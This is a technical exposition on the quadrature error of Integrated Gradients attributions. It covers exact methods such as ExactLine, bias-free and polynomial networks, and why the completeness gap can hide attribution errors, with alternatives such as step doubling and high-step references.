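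Each feature's integrand is therefore a staircase. If units switch at the path positions $\alpha_1 < \dots < \alpha_{K-1}$, and we add the endpoints $\alpha_0 = 0$ and $\alpha_K = 1$, the exact attribution is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\sum_{r=1}^{K} (\alpha_r - \alpha_{r-1})\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \bar\alpha_r(x - x')\bigr)$$

where $\bar\alpha_r$ is the midpoint of piece $r$. Any other point inside the piece would do equally well. This is still a quadrature rule, with the widths of the pieces as its weights. The lower limit on the error of fixed rules doesn't apply to it, because it chooses its points after inspecting the network.

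### ExactLine step by step

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, presented ExactLine, an algorithm that finds these pieces. It works through the network one layer at a time. A linear layer maps a straight line to another straight line, so the algorithm only needs to compute each unit's input at the two ends. If that input is $q$ at the start and $r$ at the end, and the two have opposite signs, it crosses zero at a fraction $q/(q - r)$ of the way along. ExactLine splits the line at every such crossing and applies the ReLU to the endpoints of the pieces. Each piece is still straight when it reaches the next layer, so the algorithm repeats the calculation on each one. Finally, it converts all the splits into positions on the original path.

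The paper's example is a toy loan model with two ReLU units, which take a person's age and income (in thousands of dollars):

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1.7\,\text{age} + \text{income} + 3), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2\,\text{age} - 1.3\,\text{income} + 3)$$

The path runs from a 20-year-old who earns 30 to a 30-year-old who earns 50. The first unit's input goes from −1 to 2, so the unit switches on at $\alpha = \frac13$. The second unit's input goes from 4 to −2, so that unit switches off at $\alpha = \frac23$. These two points split the path into three pieces.

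To see what another layer does, suppose that the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$. The difference $h_1 - h_2$ is −4 at the start, −2 at $\frac13$, 1 at $\frac23$ and 2 at the end. It changes sign only in the middle piece, two thirds of the way along, which is $\alpha = \frac59$ on the original path. The line now has four pieces:

| Piece | Width | Gradient for age | Gradient for income |
|---|---|---|---|
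| 0 to 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 5/9 | 2/9 | 0 | 0 |
| 5/9 to 2/3 | 1/9 | −3.7 | 2.3 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 1/3 | −1.7 | 1 |

Age changes by 10, so its attribution is $10 \times (-3.7/9 - 1.7/3) = -9.78$. Income changes by 20, so its attribution is $20 \times (2.3/9 + 1/3) = 11.78$. The two attributions sum to 2, the change in the output.

The split at $\frac13$ was unnecessary because the output unit is off on both sides of it. But it is risky to remove a split just because the output has no kink there. For example, take $F(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \frac12) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - \frac12)$ and the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. The output is zero along the whole path, but the gradient changes from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, -1)$ at the midpoint, and the exact attributions are $\frac12$ and $-\frac12$. IG therefore needs pieces on which the whole gradient is constant, not just the directional derivative.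 Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that their splits for ReLU layers meet this stricter condition.

The method also covers max pooling, which passes on the largest value in each small window of an image. The algorithm splits the line wherever a different value in a window becomes the largest. Convolutions and fully connected layers are linear, so they add no splits.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Sotoudeh and Thakur used exact attributions to test the completeness check that the 2017 paper recommends. They used three convolutional networks of increasing size, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For every test image, they computed the exact attributions against a black baseline and compared them with approximate attributions from a left sum with enough steps to pass the check.

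The mean relative error was 24.95% for the small network, 24.05% for the medium one and 45.34% for the large one. A second experiment measured how many steps each rule needed to come within 5% of the exact attributions.

| Network | Error when the check passes | Left sum, steps for 5% | Right sum, steps for 5% | Trapezoidal, steps for 5% | Exact pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.95% | 137 | 139 | 92 | 2,583 |
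| Medium | 24.05% | 150 | 148 | 92 | 3,579 |
| Large | 45.34% | 269 | 278 | 223 | 14,065 |

These are the most direct measurements of IG's attribution error on image classifiers with ReLUs, but the paper writes the completeness check as an approximate equality with no numerical tolerance, and it gives no formula for the relative error. The relative error could be the error divided by the size of the whole attribution map, or it could be an average of the percentage errors of single pixels, which pixels with attributions near zero could dominate.

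The missing tolerance matters more for interpreting the result. Even a strict check lets through errors that cancel in the total, and a loose one would also let through large errors that don't. The experiment can't show whether the errors passed because they cancelled or because the tolerance was loose, but either way the attributions were far from exact when the check was satisfied.

The table allows a rough guess at where the check stopped. If the error falls as $1/m$, an error of 5% at 137 steps corresponds to 25% at about 27 steps. The same calculation gives about 31 steps for the medium network and 30 for the large one. These would all be near the lower end of the recommended range of 20 to 300. The estimate is crude because it combines averages from two experiments with different stopping rules.

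In the second experiment, some images produced what the paper calls "lucky guess" situations, where exactly 5 steps gave a very accurate result but 4 or 6 gave a poor one. Such erratic errors are typical of integrands with jumps. To avoid counting lucky guesses, Sotoudeh and Thakur required the error to stay within 5% for up to five further steps. This rules out most of them at very low step counts, but it is a weaker test at 140 steps because adding five steps hardly moves the sample points.

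*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) also excludes images that needed more than 1,000 steps. It calls these a small number of outliers but doesn't say how many there were, so the true averages are higher than those in the table by an unknown amount. A NeurIPS reviewer asked how the averages were computed and what the variance was. The published table contains only averages, so it is little help in choosing a step count that is safe for 95% of images.

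The comparison between rules is easier to interpret because all three were tested on the same images with the same criterion. Left and right sums needed nearly the same number of steps, and the trapezoidal rule needed 20–40% fewer per image on average. This advantage is much smaller than on a smooth integrand, and it is smallest for the largest network.

The same reviewer wondered whether the trapezoidal rule is always better than left and right sums. The paper reports that every network had images on which it was less accurate than left and right sums. With the same intervals, the trapezoidal rule cannot be worse than both, because it is their average and so its error is at most the larger of theirs. But it can be worse than one of them. With the same number of gradients, it has one fewer interval, so it can be worse than both.

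Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the trapezoidal rule. The official IG code adopted it because of their results, according to *SyReNN*, a later paper about the software by Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur. Sotoudeh and Thakur also suggest running ExactLine on a set of test images before deployment to find how many steps the network needs for the desired accuracy, and using that number afterwards. This seems a better use of the method than computing every integral exactly, since the exact answer for the large network takes about 63 times as many gradients as a trapezoidal sum with 5% error.

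### How many pieces a line can have

An exact attribution requires one gradient per piece, so the amount of computation depends on the number of pieces. In the worst case, a layer with $d$ units splits every piece it receives into $d + 1$, so $l$ layers can produce on the order of $d^l$ pieces. Four layers of 1,000 units could produce about a trillion pieces.

Typical networks come nowhere near this. Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, proved that a fully connected ReLU network with one input and random weights has, on average, about as many kinks as hidden units if its layers are very wide. For the four layers above, that would be about 4,000. The input to each unit in such a network behaves like a random Gaussian curve. They calculate how often the curve changes sign between two points $A$ and $B$, which for a unit in layer $\ell$ is on average

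$$\frac1\pi\left[\arctan\frac{\sqrt2\,B}{\sqrt\ell\,\sigma_b} - \arctan\frac{\sqrt2\,A}{\sqrt\ell\,\sigma_b}\right]$$

times, where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the biases. Over the entire real line this equals 1, so each unit creates one kink on average. Nearly all of these kinks reach the output, because a kink can disappear only if every unit in a later layer is off at that point.

An IG path covers only part of a line, and for the segment from 0 to any positive $B$, the formula gives less than one half. The same calculation applies to a network with many inputs on a straight path from a zero baseline, because the first layer then acts on what is effectively a single input that grows from zero. A random network of this kind should therefore have fewer than half as many kinks on the path as it has hidden units.

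The theorem concerns untrained, fully connected networks, and training can change the number of pieces considerably. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted pieces around test images and found significantly fewer in networks trained with DiffAI, a method for making classifiers robust to small changes in the input, than in ordinary networks. The number also depends on the line's direction. On CIFAR-10, lines towards an adversarial version of an image (one altered slightly to fool the classifier) typically crossed 1.7 to 1.8 times as many pieces per unit of distance as lines in random directions. The piece count for one network and baseline is therefore only a rough guide to the count for another.

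Sotoudeh and colleagues report that finding the pieces for 100 lines took 20.8 seconds on the small CIFAR-10 network, 183.3 on the medium one and 615.5 on the large one, or about 0.2 to 6.2 seconds per line. These times exclude computing the gradients. On large networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, ExactLine took over an hour, mostly because of very large max-pooling layers. Storing the activations at thousands of split points could also require hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

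### Where ExactLine stops working

ExactLine requires a piecewise linear network. Smooth activations such as tanh, or the GELU used in many language models, make the gradient vary within every piece, and Sotoudeh and Thakur left tanh to future work. ExactLine also cannot handle attention layers, because they multiply activations with each other and apply a softmax. Since a classifier also uses a softmax to compute its probabilities, the method can explain its logits but not its probabilities.

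Batch normalization is compatible with ExactLine because a trained network normally applies it with fixed means and variances, which makes it an ordinary linear layer. Layer normalization, which is common in language models, is not piecewise linear because it divides by a standard deviation computed from the current input. Together these restrictions exclude standard transformers.

Even where the method applies, "exact" means exact up to floating-point rounding. Rounding shifts the split points slightly, usually with little effect. The code page for 95616ARG's *SyReNN* warns of "non-linear hotspots" where rounding matters more, especially when the line includes the origin. Many units there have inputs close to zero, which is where they switch. The page recommends avoiding the origin where possible, which is inconvenient for IG because the all-zero input is a popular baseline.

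### One gradient for networks without biases

A zero baseline helps when a ReLU network has no biases, because the whole path $\alpha x$ is then a single linear piece. The input to every first-layer unit is proportional to $\alpha$, so its sign is the same for all $\alpha > 0$. The layer's outputs are therefore also proportional to $\alpha$, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer, so no unit switches after the start of the path.

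Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, turned this into a one-line formula for IG. Such a network satisfies $F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x)$ for every $\alpha > 0$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ gives

$$\alpha\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

where the factor on the left comes from the chain rule. After dividing by $\alpha$, we see that the gradient is the same at $\alpha x$ as at $x$. The integral over the path is therefore just the gradient at the input, and

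$$\mathrm{IG}_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

This is "input times gradient", an older attribution method that generally differs from IG. The proof extends to functions with $F(\alpha x) = \alpha^k F(x)$ for some $k \ge 1$. Their gradient at $\alpha x$ is $\alpha^{k-1}$ times the gradient at $x$, and $\alpha^{k-1}$ integrates to $1/k$, so the attribution is input times gradient divided by $k$. The earlier example $x_1^2x_2$ has $k = 3$ and gradient $(2, 1)$ at $(1, 1)$, so its exact attributions there are $\frac23$ and $\frac13$.

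The baseline is the only problematic point, because every unit of a bias-free network is at its kink there. For a plain ReLU network, common software therefore returns a gradient of zero at the baseline. A left sum with $m$ steps includes this point and so underestimates every attribution by a fraction $1/m$, while a right sum omits it and is exact with a single step.

Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases. They measured top-5 accuracy and how much input times gradient differed from a numerical approximation of IG.

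| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Without biases | Difference from IG with biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The formula is exact, so the remaining differences of up to 1.2% come from the numerical approximation. In networks with biases, input times gradient is a very poor substitute for IG. On the bias-free AlexNet, the formula's scores on four measures of attribution quality almost exactly matched those of IG with 128 steps.

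The saving matters most when training itself uses attributions, for example to penalize a network for relying on the wrong features. Hesse and colleagues estimate that training a ResNet-50 this way with Expected Gradients, a sampling method related to IG, would take about 130 times as long as with their formula if each attribution used 32 samples. On a small set of medical data, Expected Gradients needed about 32 samples to produce an equally good model. With more samples it did slightly better, which they attribute to their own method's fixed baseline and lack of bias terms.

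The design has drawbacks besides any loss of accuracy. The network must be trained without biases from the start, because removing them afterward would change the function it computes. Batch normalization usually has to go too, since it adds a shift that acts like a bias. The network always outputs zero for an all-zero input, and the formula holds only for that baseline, which tends to give little attribution to features with values near zero. Hesse and colleagues advise checking whether a particular model can do without biases before adopting the method.

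### Polynomial networks and a finite Gauss rule

The polynomial graph network of Feng and colleagues, called PolyGIN, allows any baseline. It modifies the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), in which each node of a graph repeatedly adds up its neighbours' features and transforms the result. In place of ReLU, PolyGIN uses the activation

$$\sigma(z) = z + \theta z^2$$

with a learned coefficient $\theta$ for each unit. It also replaces normalization with multiplication by learned constants. All other operations are linear, so the logit is a polynomial in the input features.

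Each activation at most doubles the degree of this polynomial. After $L$ blocks the degree is at most $2^L$, and the partial derivatives have degree at most $2^L - 1$. Along a straight path, every integrand is a polynomial in $\alpha$ of at most that degree. Gauss-Legendre quadrature with $n$ points is exact up to degree $2n - 1$, so it needs $2^{L-1}$ points. One block requires one gradient evaluation, at the midpoint of the path, two blocks require two, and the four-block networks in the paper require eight. In the experiments, the completeness gap fell to the level of 32-bit rounding error at eight points, as predicted, while trapezoidal and Simpson sums still had visible gaps with few points.

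Feng and colleagues compared the accuracy of PolyGIN with that of an ordinary GIN on five data sets, with ten training runs each. PolyGIN was less accurate on four of them, by 0.05 to 0.86 percentage points. It was 0.72 points more accurate on BACE, a set of molecules, but that difference is well within the variation between runs. PolyGIN often took longer to train, with 9,000 passes through the data instead of 4,000 on one data set and 800 instead of 100 on another.

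Depth is a more serious restriction because the number of points doubles with every block. Ten blocks would need 512 gradients, more than most people use for ordinary IG. Repeated squaring can also make the activations very large, and the learned scaling doesn't guarantee that a deep network stays stable. Feng and colleagues therefore used a moderate number of blocks.

Captum's default of 50 Gauss points already gives exact attributions for a PolyGIN with up to six blocks, because the rule is exact for polynomials up to degree 99. The theorem shows that eight points are enough for four blocks and guarantees that each feature's attribution is exact. In a comparison on the same trained PolyGIN networks, numerical IG scored nearly the same as the exact method on tests that remove or keep the highest-ranked nodes and track the prediction. Its 50 points were already accurate enough for those tests,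 so the exact rule reduced computation without noticeably improving the explanations.

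## What the completeness gap measures and what it misses

Most people who use IG have neither exact attributions nor a network designed to provide them, but they can compute the completeness gap. The gap measures how accurately the quadrature rule has integrated a single function, the directional derivative. A large gap, if computed correctly, proves that some attributions are wrong, but attribution errors can be any size even when the gap is zero.

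### The gap as a sum of errors

Let $g_i(\alpha)$ be feature $i$'s integrand multiplied by the feature's change from the baseline, so that the integral of $g_i$ is the exact attribution. The directional derivative is then $D(\alpha) = \sum_i g_i(\alpha)$. A rule with points $\alpha_k$ and weights $w_k$ makes an attribution error of

$$E_i = \sum_k w_k\,g_i(\alpha_k) - \int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

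Adding these errors over all features gives

$$\sum_i E_i = \sum_k w_k\,D(\alpha_k) - \int_0^1 D(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

The first term on the right is the sum of the computed attributions, and the second is $F(x) - F(x')$ by completeness, so the right-hand side is the completeness gap. This gap is both the rule's error in integrating $D$ and the signed sum of the attribution errors.

Feng and colleagues prove the first equality for right Riemann sums and use it to justify measuring integration error by the gap. This is correct for the integral of $D$, but a heatmap shows the separate integrals of the $g_i$, and the equality places no upper limit on their errors.

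It does place a lower limit on them. By the triangle inequality,

$$\Bigl|\sum_i E_i\Bigr| \le \sum_i |E_i|$$

so the absolute gap is at most the total absolute error, and the two are equal only if no errors have opposite signs. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* makes this point about its own use of the relative gap. It still defends the gap as a helpful proxy, on the grounds that near-perfect attribution maps have a gap near zero and very inaccurate ones will, on average, have a large one. The first half of this follows from the inequality. The second half depends on how much the errors cancel, which varies from model to model.

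Errors in different features can cancel in the gap. If the errors of $n$ features were independent, with the same normal distribution around zero, the gap would typically be roughly $1/\sqrt n$ of the total absolute error, or about 1/388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Real errors are not independent, because all features share the same points on the path. When a unit in a late layer switches between two points, for example, the integration rule misplaces the jump by the same amount for every feature. The actual ratio of the gap to the total absolute error can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the gap alone doesn't determine it.

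### Large errors with no gap

Take $F(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1^2 - x_2^2 + x_3$, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones. The three integrands are $2\alpha$, $-2\alpha$ and 1, so the exact attributions are 1, −1 and 1. A right sum with $m$ steps gives

$$\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m \frac{2k}{m} = 1 + \frac1m$$

for the first feature, the negative of this for the second, and exactly 1 for the third.

| Steps | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Completeness gap | Total absolute error |
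|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | −1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1.01 | −1.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| exact | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is zero for any number of steps because the first two integrands cancel, leaving a directional derivative of 1 along the whole path. Someone who follows the 2017 advice to add steps until the attributions sum to the change in output would stop after one step, with two of the three attributions wrong by 100%. A one-step left sum also has no gap, and it gives attributions of 0, 0 and 1, as if the first two features had no influence.

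The errors cancel exactly here because the example has an exact symmetry, which a trained network will not have. But partial cancellation can still hide errors from the check, and may have contributed to the errors of 25–45% that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured in attributions that had passed it.

### A large gap with the right proportions

By contrast, the errors do not cancel for the function $x_1^2x_2$ from the comparison of integration rules. Its ten-step right sum had a relative gap of 15.5%, far outside the recommended 5%. Both errors are positive, so the gap equals the total absolute error.

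Yet the first attribution is still exactly twice the second. Heatmap software usually rescales attributions before it assigns colours, for instance by dividing them all by the largest. After rescaling, the ten-step heatmap is identical to the exact one. Insertion and deletion scores don't change either.

A classifier's probability can come close to this case. If the logit's gradient hardly changes over the stretch where the probability rises, the factor $p(1-p)$ gives all the integrands nearly the same shape there. A coarse rule may then produce attributions that are far too large or too small but almost in the right proportions to one another. In such a model, the completeness gap overstates the visible effect of the integration error.

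### Absolute and relative gaps

The absolute gap is in the units of the model's output, so it should be judged relative to the change in that output. An example in Captum's documentation computes attributions for a small softmax classifier with 40 input features and reports a gap of 0.00014. The attributions sum to about −0.063, so the relative gap is about 0.2%. If the output had changed by only 0.0003, the same absolute gap would be almost half the change. Positive and negative attributions also largely cancel in this example, since the absolute values of the 40 attributions add up to about 0.71, eleven times the size of their sum.

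Dividing by the change in output makes gaps comparable between models, but it fails when the output barely changes. Consider two functions that differ only in the sign of their second term, again with a baseline of zeros, an input of ones and a right sum with ten steps:

| Function | Attributions | Exact | Change in output | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^2 + 0.99x_2$ | 1.1, 0.99 | 1, 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.1 | 5% |
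| $x_1^2 - 0.99x_2$ | 1.1, −0.99 | 1, −0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000% |

The attribution errors are the same in both rows, 0.1 for the first feature and none for the second. The relative gap is 200 times larger in the second row only because the two features nearly cancel in the output. A few inputs like this can dominate the average relative gap over a data set.

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, avoid the problem by dividing the sum of the absolute gaps over a batch of inputs by the sum of the absolute changes in output. Forecasters call the same ratio weighted absolute percentage error. Inputs with large output changes dominate the ratio, so it can hide poor results on the rest. For their two biological data sets, where output changes near zero are more common, Michiels and colleagues report only the distribution of the absolute gap.

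For a single input, one could instead divide the gap by the sum of the absolute attributions, which gives 4.8% for both functions in the table. But noisy attributions increase this sum, which makes the gap look smaller.

Captum and Alibi both return the gap as a signed value, so positive and negative gaps can cancel in an average over many inputs. Averaging the absolute values avoids this.

### Gaps that more steps do not close

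If integration error is the only cause of a gap, adding enough steps will shrink it towards zero. A gap that levels off at a nonzero value has a different cause, and more steps will only waste computation.

If the output jumps at some point on the path, the gradients on either side don't include the jump, and adding steps doesn't recover it. For example, let $F(x) = x$ for $x \le \frac12$ and $F(x) = x + 1$ for $x > \frac12$. Between baseline 0 and input 1, the output changes by 2, but the gradient is 1 at every sampled point, so the attribution is 1 and the gap is −1 with any number of steps. In general, the gap approaches minus the net sum of the jumps as the number of steps grows. Hard thresholds, rounding inside the network, and routing switches in mixture-of-experts models all have this effect. Even exact integrals don't satisfy completeness in these cases, so the gap is no longer the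 sum of the attribution errors.

Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, should be inactive when attributions are computed. If it stays on, each gradient comes from a different random version of the network, and so does each of the two outputs in the completeness check. More steps average out the randomness in the gradients but not in the two outputs, so the gap settles at a random value that changes when the calculation is repeated on the same input. Batch normalization in training mode causes a related problem because it normalizes each path point with statistics from its batch, which makes the function depend on which points are batched together.

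Rounding sets a lower limit on the gap, and low-precision arithmetic raises that limit. Michiels and colleagues included plain IG in a test on a linear model, where it has no integration error, and the relative gap was still between $5.5 \times 10^{-8}$ and $8.2 \times 10^{-8}$, which is about the precision of 32-bit numbers. A limit that low is harmless, but many large models run in 16-bit formats. In one of these, bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If a logit rises from 20 to 20.1, the stored change is 0.125, so even perfect attributions would appear to have a gap of 20%.

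The completeness check must use the same output that the gradients came from. The gap is meaningless if the attributions are for a logit but their sum is compared with a difference in probabilities or in another class's score.

Mistakes are particularly easy to make with single-output classifiers. If the output $p$ is the probability of the positive class, explaining the negative class means explaining $1 - p$, which reverses the sign of every gradient. Seldon's published code for Alibi reverses the signs correctly in the attributions, but its gap calculation appears to have them the wrong way round, using $-p$ for the positive class and $1 + p$ for the negative one. Suppose $p$ rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and the attributions for the positive class correctly sum to 0.7. The code then computes a change of −0.7 and returns a gap of 1.4. For either class, perfect attributions would appear to have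 a gap of twice the change in output.

The same code logs a warning if a user explains a single-output model without choosing a target class. For a classifier, the attributions may then refer to the positive class when the user wants to explain a negative prediction. The gap can't reveal this mistake, because the attributions and the outputs refer to the same unintended class.

The completeness gap can also miss a problem with the baseline. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) explains how uncertain a language model is about its answers to medical questions, using other questions as baselines. It cuts or pads each baseline question to the length of the original and processes it with the original's attention mask, which marks the positions that the model should ignore. The model's uncertainty about this prepared baseline can differ from its uncertainty about the question in its normal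 form, so the attributions may sum correctly to the wrong difference. *XU-RS* therefore separately measures how much the preparation changes the output.

**Wrong weights.** The error from Alibi's faulty trapezoidal weights at least shrinks as the number of points grows. Errors from other wrong weights may not shrink at all. If a rule in effect multiplies the gradient at each path position by a factor $h(\alpha)$, then with many steps the gap approaches

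$$\int_0^1 (h(\alpha) - 1)\,D(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

Kamalov and colleagues use this quantity to show that path-weighted variants of IG generally lose completeness, but it can be zero by coincidence for a particular input. With $h(\alpha) = 2\alpha$, the function $x_1^2 - x_2^2 + x_3$ gets attributions of 4/3, −4/3 and 1 in the limit of infinitely many steps. These sum to the correct total of 1, so the check passes even though the weights are badly wrong.

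### A gap with two numerical sources

*Causal Integrated Gradients* shows that even a well-behaved gap can be hard to interpret. The method is for inputs with known causal links, such as a protein that regulates a gene. Plain IG tends to credit the gene, whereas the causal version also credits the protein for its effect through the gene. Part of each feature is not explained by its causes, and the method needs the rate at which that part changes along the path. Michiels and colleagues estimate this rate from the difference between neighbouring path points, which adds a finite-difference error to the usual integration error.

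On the synthetic data, with 100 steps, the causal method's gap by the batch measure was 0.14–0.20% of the change in output, tens of thousands of times larger than plain IG's. On real gene-expression data, its median absolute gap was 0.0675, against 0.0033 for plain IG. The researchers suggest that the statistical model of the causal links fits real data imperfectly, and that its fitting errors may not vary smoothly along the path.

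They also varied the number of steps on the synthetic data and found that the gap roughly halved each time the number doubled. This is good evidence that the numerical error vanishes in the limit. But as Michiels and colleagues acknowledge, they can't separate the two sources this way, because both shrink at the same rate.

The paper argues that gaps of this size are unlikely to affect its results, since all its evaluations use only the feature rankings. That may well be true, but the gap is only a lower bound on the total error, so comparing the rankings at two step counts would be more convincing. A small gap also doesn't show that the causal graph is correct, because completeness is proved for any differentiable model of the causal links, including a wrong one.

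### Why rescaling removes the check

A tempting way to get rid of a gap is to multiply all the attributions by the same factor,

$$c = \frac{F(x) - F(x')}{\sum_i \widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i}$$

so that they add up to the right total. After this the gap is zero whatever the original errors were, and it no longer contains any information about them. Even attributions from random numbers would pass, as long as their sum was not zero.

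Rescaling repairs the attributions of $x_1^2x_2$, because all of them have the same percentage error. It doesn't change the attributions of $x_1^2 - x_2^2 + x_3$, because their sum was already right. It makes the attributions of $x_1^2 - 0.99x_2$ much worse. The computed values, 1.1 and −0.99, sum to 0.11 instead of 0.01, so rescaling divides both by 11 and produces 0.1 and −0.09. The total absolute error rises from 0.1 to 1.8.

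The rescaling factor can be negative. For $x_1^2 - 1.05x_2$, the ten-step attributions are 1.1 and −1.05, which sum to 0.05, while the output changes by −0.05. Rescaling multiplies both attributions by −1, which gives each feature the wrong sign.

Michiels and colleagues report attributions without this normalization, so their gaps remain meaningful. Anyone who wants rescaled attributions for display can record the gap before rescaling. As with normalized attributions, the gap is uninformative for IDGI, a variant of IG whose attributions have the correct sum by construction.

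### Doubling the steps

A better check is to compute the attributions twice, with $m$ and $2m$ steps, and compare them feature by feature, so that errors of opposite sign in different features cannot cancel.

The difference also gives an estimate of the remaining error. Suppose a feature's attribution error is about $C/m^p$, where $C$ is a constant and $p$ is 1 for a right sum or 2 for the midpoint rule on a smooth integrand. If $A_m$ is the attribution with $m$ steps, then

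$$A_m - A_{2m} \approx \frac{C}{m^p} - \frac{C}{(2m)^p} = (2^p - 1)\,\frac{C}{(2m)^p}$$

The remaining error at $2m$ steps is therefore about equal to the difference for $p = 1$ and a third of it for $p = 2$. In the example $x_1^2 - x_2^2 + x_3$, the first attribution falls from 1.1 with ten steps to 1.05 with twenty. The estimated remaining error is 0.05, which equals the true error, even though the completeness gap is zero at both step counts.

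For a whole attribution map, one can divide the sum of the absolute differences by the sum of the absolute attributions at $2m$ steps. In this example that gives 0.1/3.1, or about 3%. Percentage differences for single features are less useful, because they can be very large when a feature's attribution is near zero.

The extra computation needed to double the number of steps depends on the rule. A right sum with $2m$ steps includes all the points of the one with $m$, so software that keeps the earlier gradients only has to compute $m$ new ones. The trapezoidal rule also needs $m$ new gradients, because its additional point, at the start of the path, is the same in both sums. The midpoint rule reuses its points only when the number of steps triples. Gauss-Legendre quadrature reuses almost none, so the original and doubled calculations together take three times as many gradients as the original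 alone.

Comparing attributions at two step counts can miss the error when the integrand jumps. For $F(x) = \min(x, 0.54)$ from 0 to 1, the gradient drops from 1 to 0 at $\alpha = 0.54$. Right sums with 10 and 20 steps both give 0.5, so the attribution looks converged, but the exact value is 0.54. The completeness gap of −0.04, or 7% of the change in output, reveals this error. For $\min(x_1, 0.54) - \min(x_2, 0.54)$, both checks fail, because the two errors cancel in the completeness gap and neither attribution changes between 10 and 20 steps. With 40 steps the attributions move to 0.525 and −0.525, so it helps to try a third step count.

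*GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026), a tool for inspecting weather and ocean forecasting models, combines step doubling with the completeness gap. It reports the correlation between the attributions at $m$ and $2m$ steps, the correlation between their rankings, and the relative completeness gap. Using both checks is sensible because correlation is unaffected by any factor common to all attributions. For $x_1^2x_2$, the correlation would be perfect at every step count, and only the gap would show that the attributions are too large.

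### Comparing with a high-step reference

Another option is to compute the attributions once with many more steps and treat the result as the truth. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a checklist for papers that report attributions. Its example entry gives an integration error below 1% at 200 steps, measured against a 2,000-step reference. This is much more informative than a step count alone, because it gives the measured error for that model.

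The reference has its own error. If errors fall as $1/m$ and the reference uses $r$ times as many steps, the measured difference is $1 - 1/r$ of the true error. The comparison therefore understates the error by about 10% when $r = 10$, which hardly matters, but by half when $r = 2$. Lucatelli and colleagues use 64 steps as their ground truth, so by this estimate their comparison would understate the error at 32 steps by half.

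A reference computed with the same code also shares that code's mistakes. Wrong weights, a faulty baseline or the wrong output affect both sets of attributions equally, so the two can agree closely even when both are wrong. The completeness gap can catch some of these mistakes, so it is worth keeping even when stronger checks are available.

### The pathway study

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these checks. It extends IG from input features to pathways, which are chains of connected neurons from the input to the output. A pathway's contribution is the product of the derivatives along its links, integrated from the baseline to the input. The contributions of all the pathways that start at one pixel sum to that pixel's IG attribution, and the contributions of all the pathways in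 the network sum to the change in output.

The study looks for pathways that cancel each other. One of its main examples is a neuron in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. On images of the digit 3, the neuron is often active but has little net effect on the score for 3, because strong positive and negative pathways behind it nearly cancel. A small completeness gap would be weak evidence that the attributions to these pathways are accurate, since their errors could cancel too.

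Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether single pathways converged. They used a black baseline, 1,012 images of the digit 3 and the 16,384 pathways that lead from this neuron to the score. They compared results at 64 steps, the number used in the main analysis, with a 512-step reference. The differences were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical pathway contribution, both for the average over all images and for the individual images they examined.

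They also measured the share of the top $k$ pathways at each step count that were still in the top $k$ at 512 steps. At 64 steps, this share was above 0.9 on the vast majority of images for $k$ of 10, 100 and 1,000, so 64 steps were clearly enough for this network and neuron. The 512-step reference uses eight times as many steps, so its own error should change these results very little.

At 8 steps, the gap for the whole network was already below 1% of the change in output, yet the contributions of all 16,384 pathways were exactly zero for 179 of the 1,012 images. At 16 steps, this happened for only 38 images. The neuron was probably active only on a short stretch near the baseline, which the coarser sum skipped. A researcher who relied on the gap could have stopped at 8 steps and concluded that the neuron played no part in the 179 images.

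There is less evidence for the larger model in the same paper, ViT-B/16, an image classifier that uses attention layers. For images of pill bottles, the gap was 1.8% of the change in output at 128 steps, 0.9% at 256 and 0.2% at 512. For three other classes, it was between 0.05% and 1.1% at 512 steps. Liu and colleagues consider 512 steps well converged and use that number to analyze this model. However, these gaps are for averages over a class, so errors can cancel between images as well as between pathways. Liu and colleagues report no comparison of single pathways for this model like the one for the digit network.

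### Stable rankings and stable conclusions

Overlap between top-ranked features is a useful check when only the ranking matters, but a stable ranking doesn't imply accurate attributions. Achara and colleagues constructed examples in which the word ranking stayed stable while the attribution values were inaccurate. For $x_1^2x_2$, for example, a right sum with a single step ranks the two features correctly but gives attributions of 2 and 1 instead of 2/3 and 1/3.

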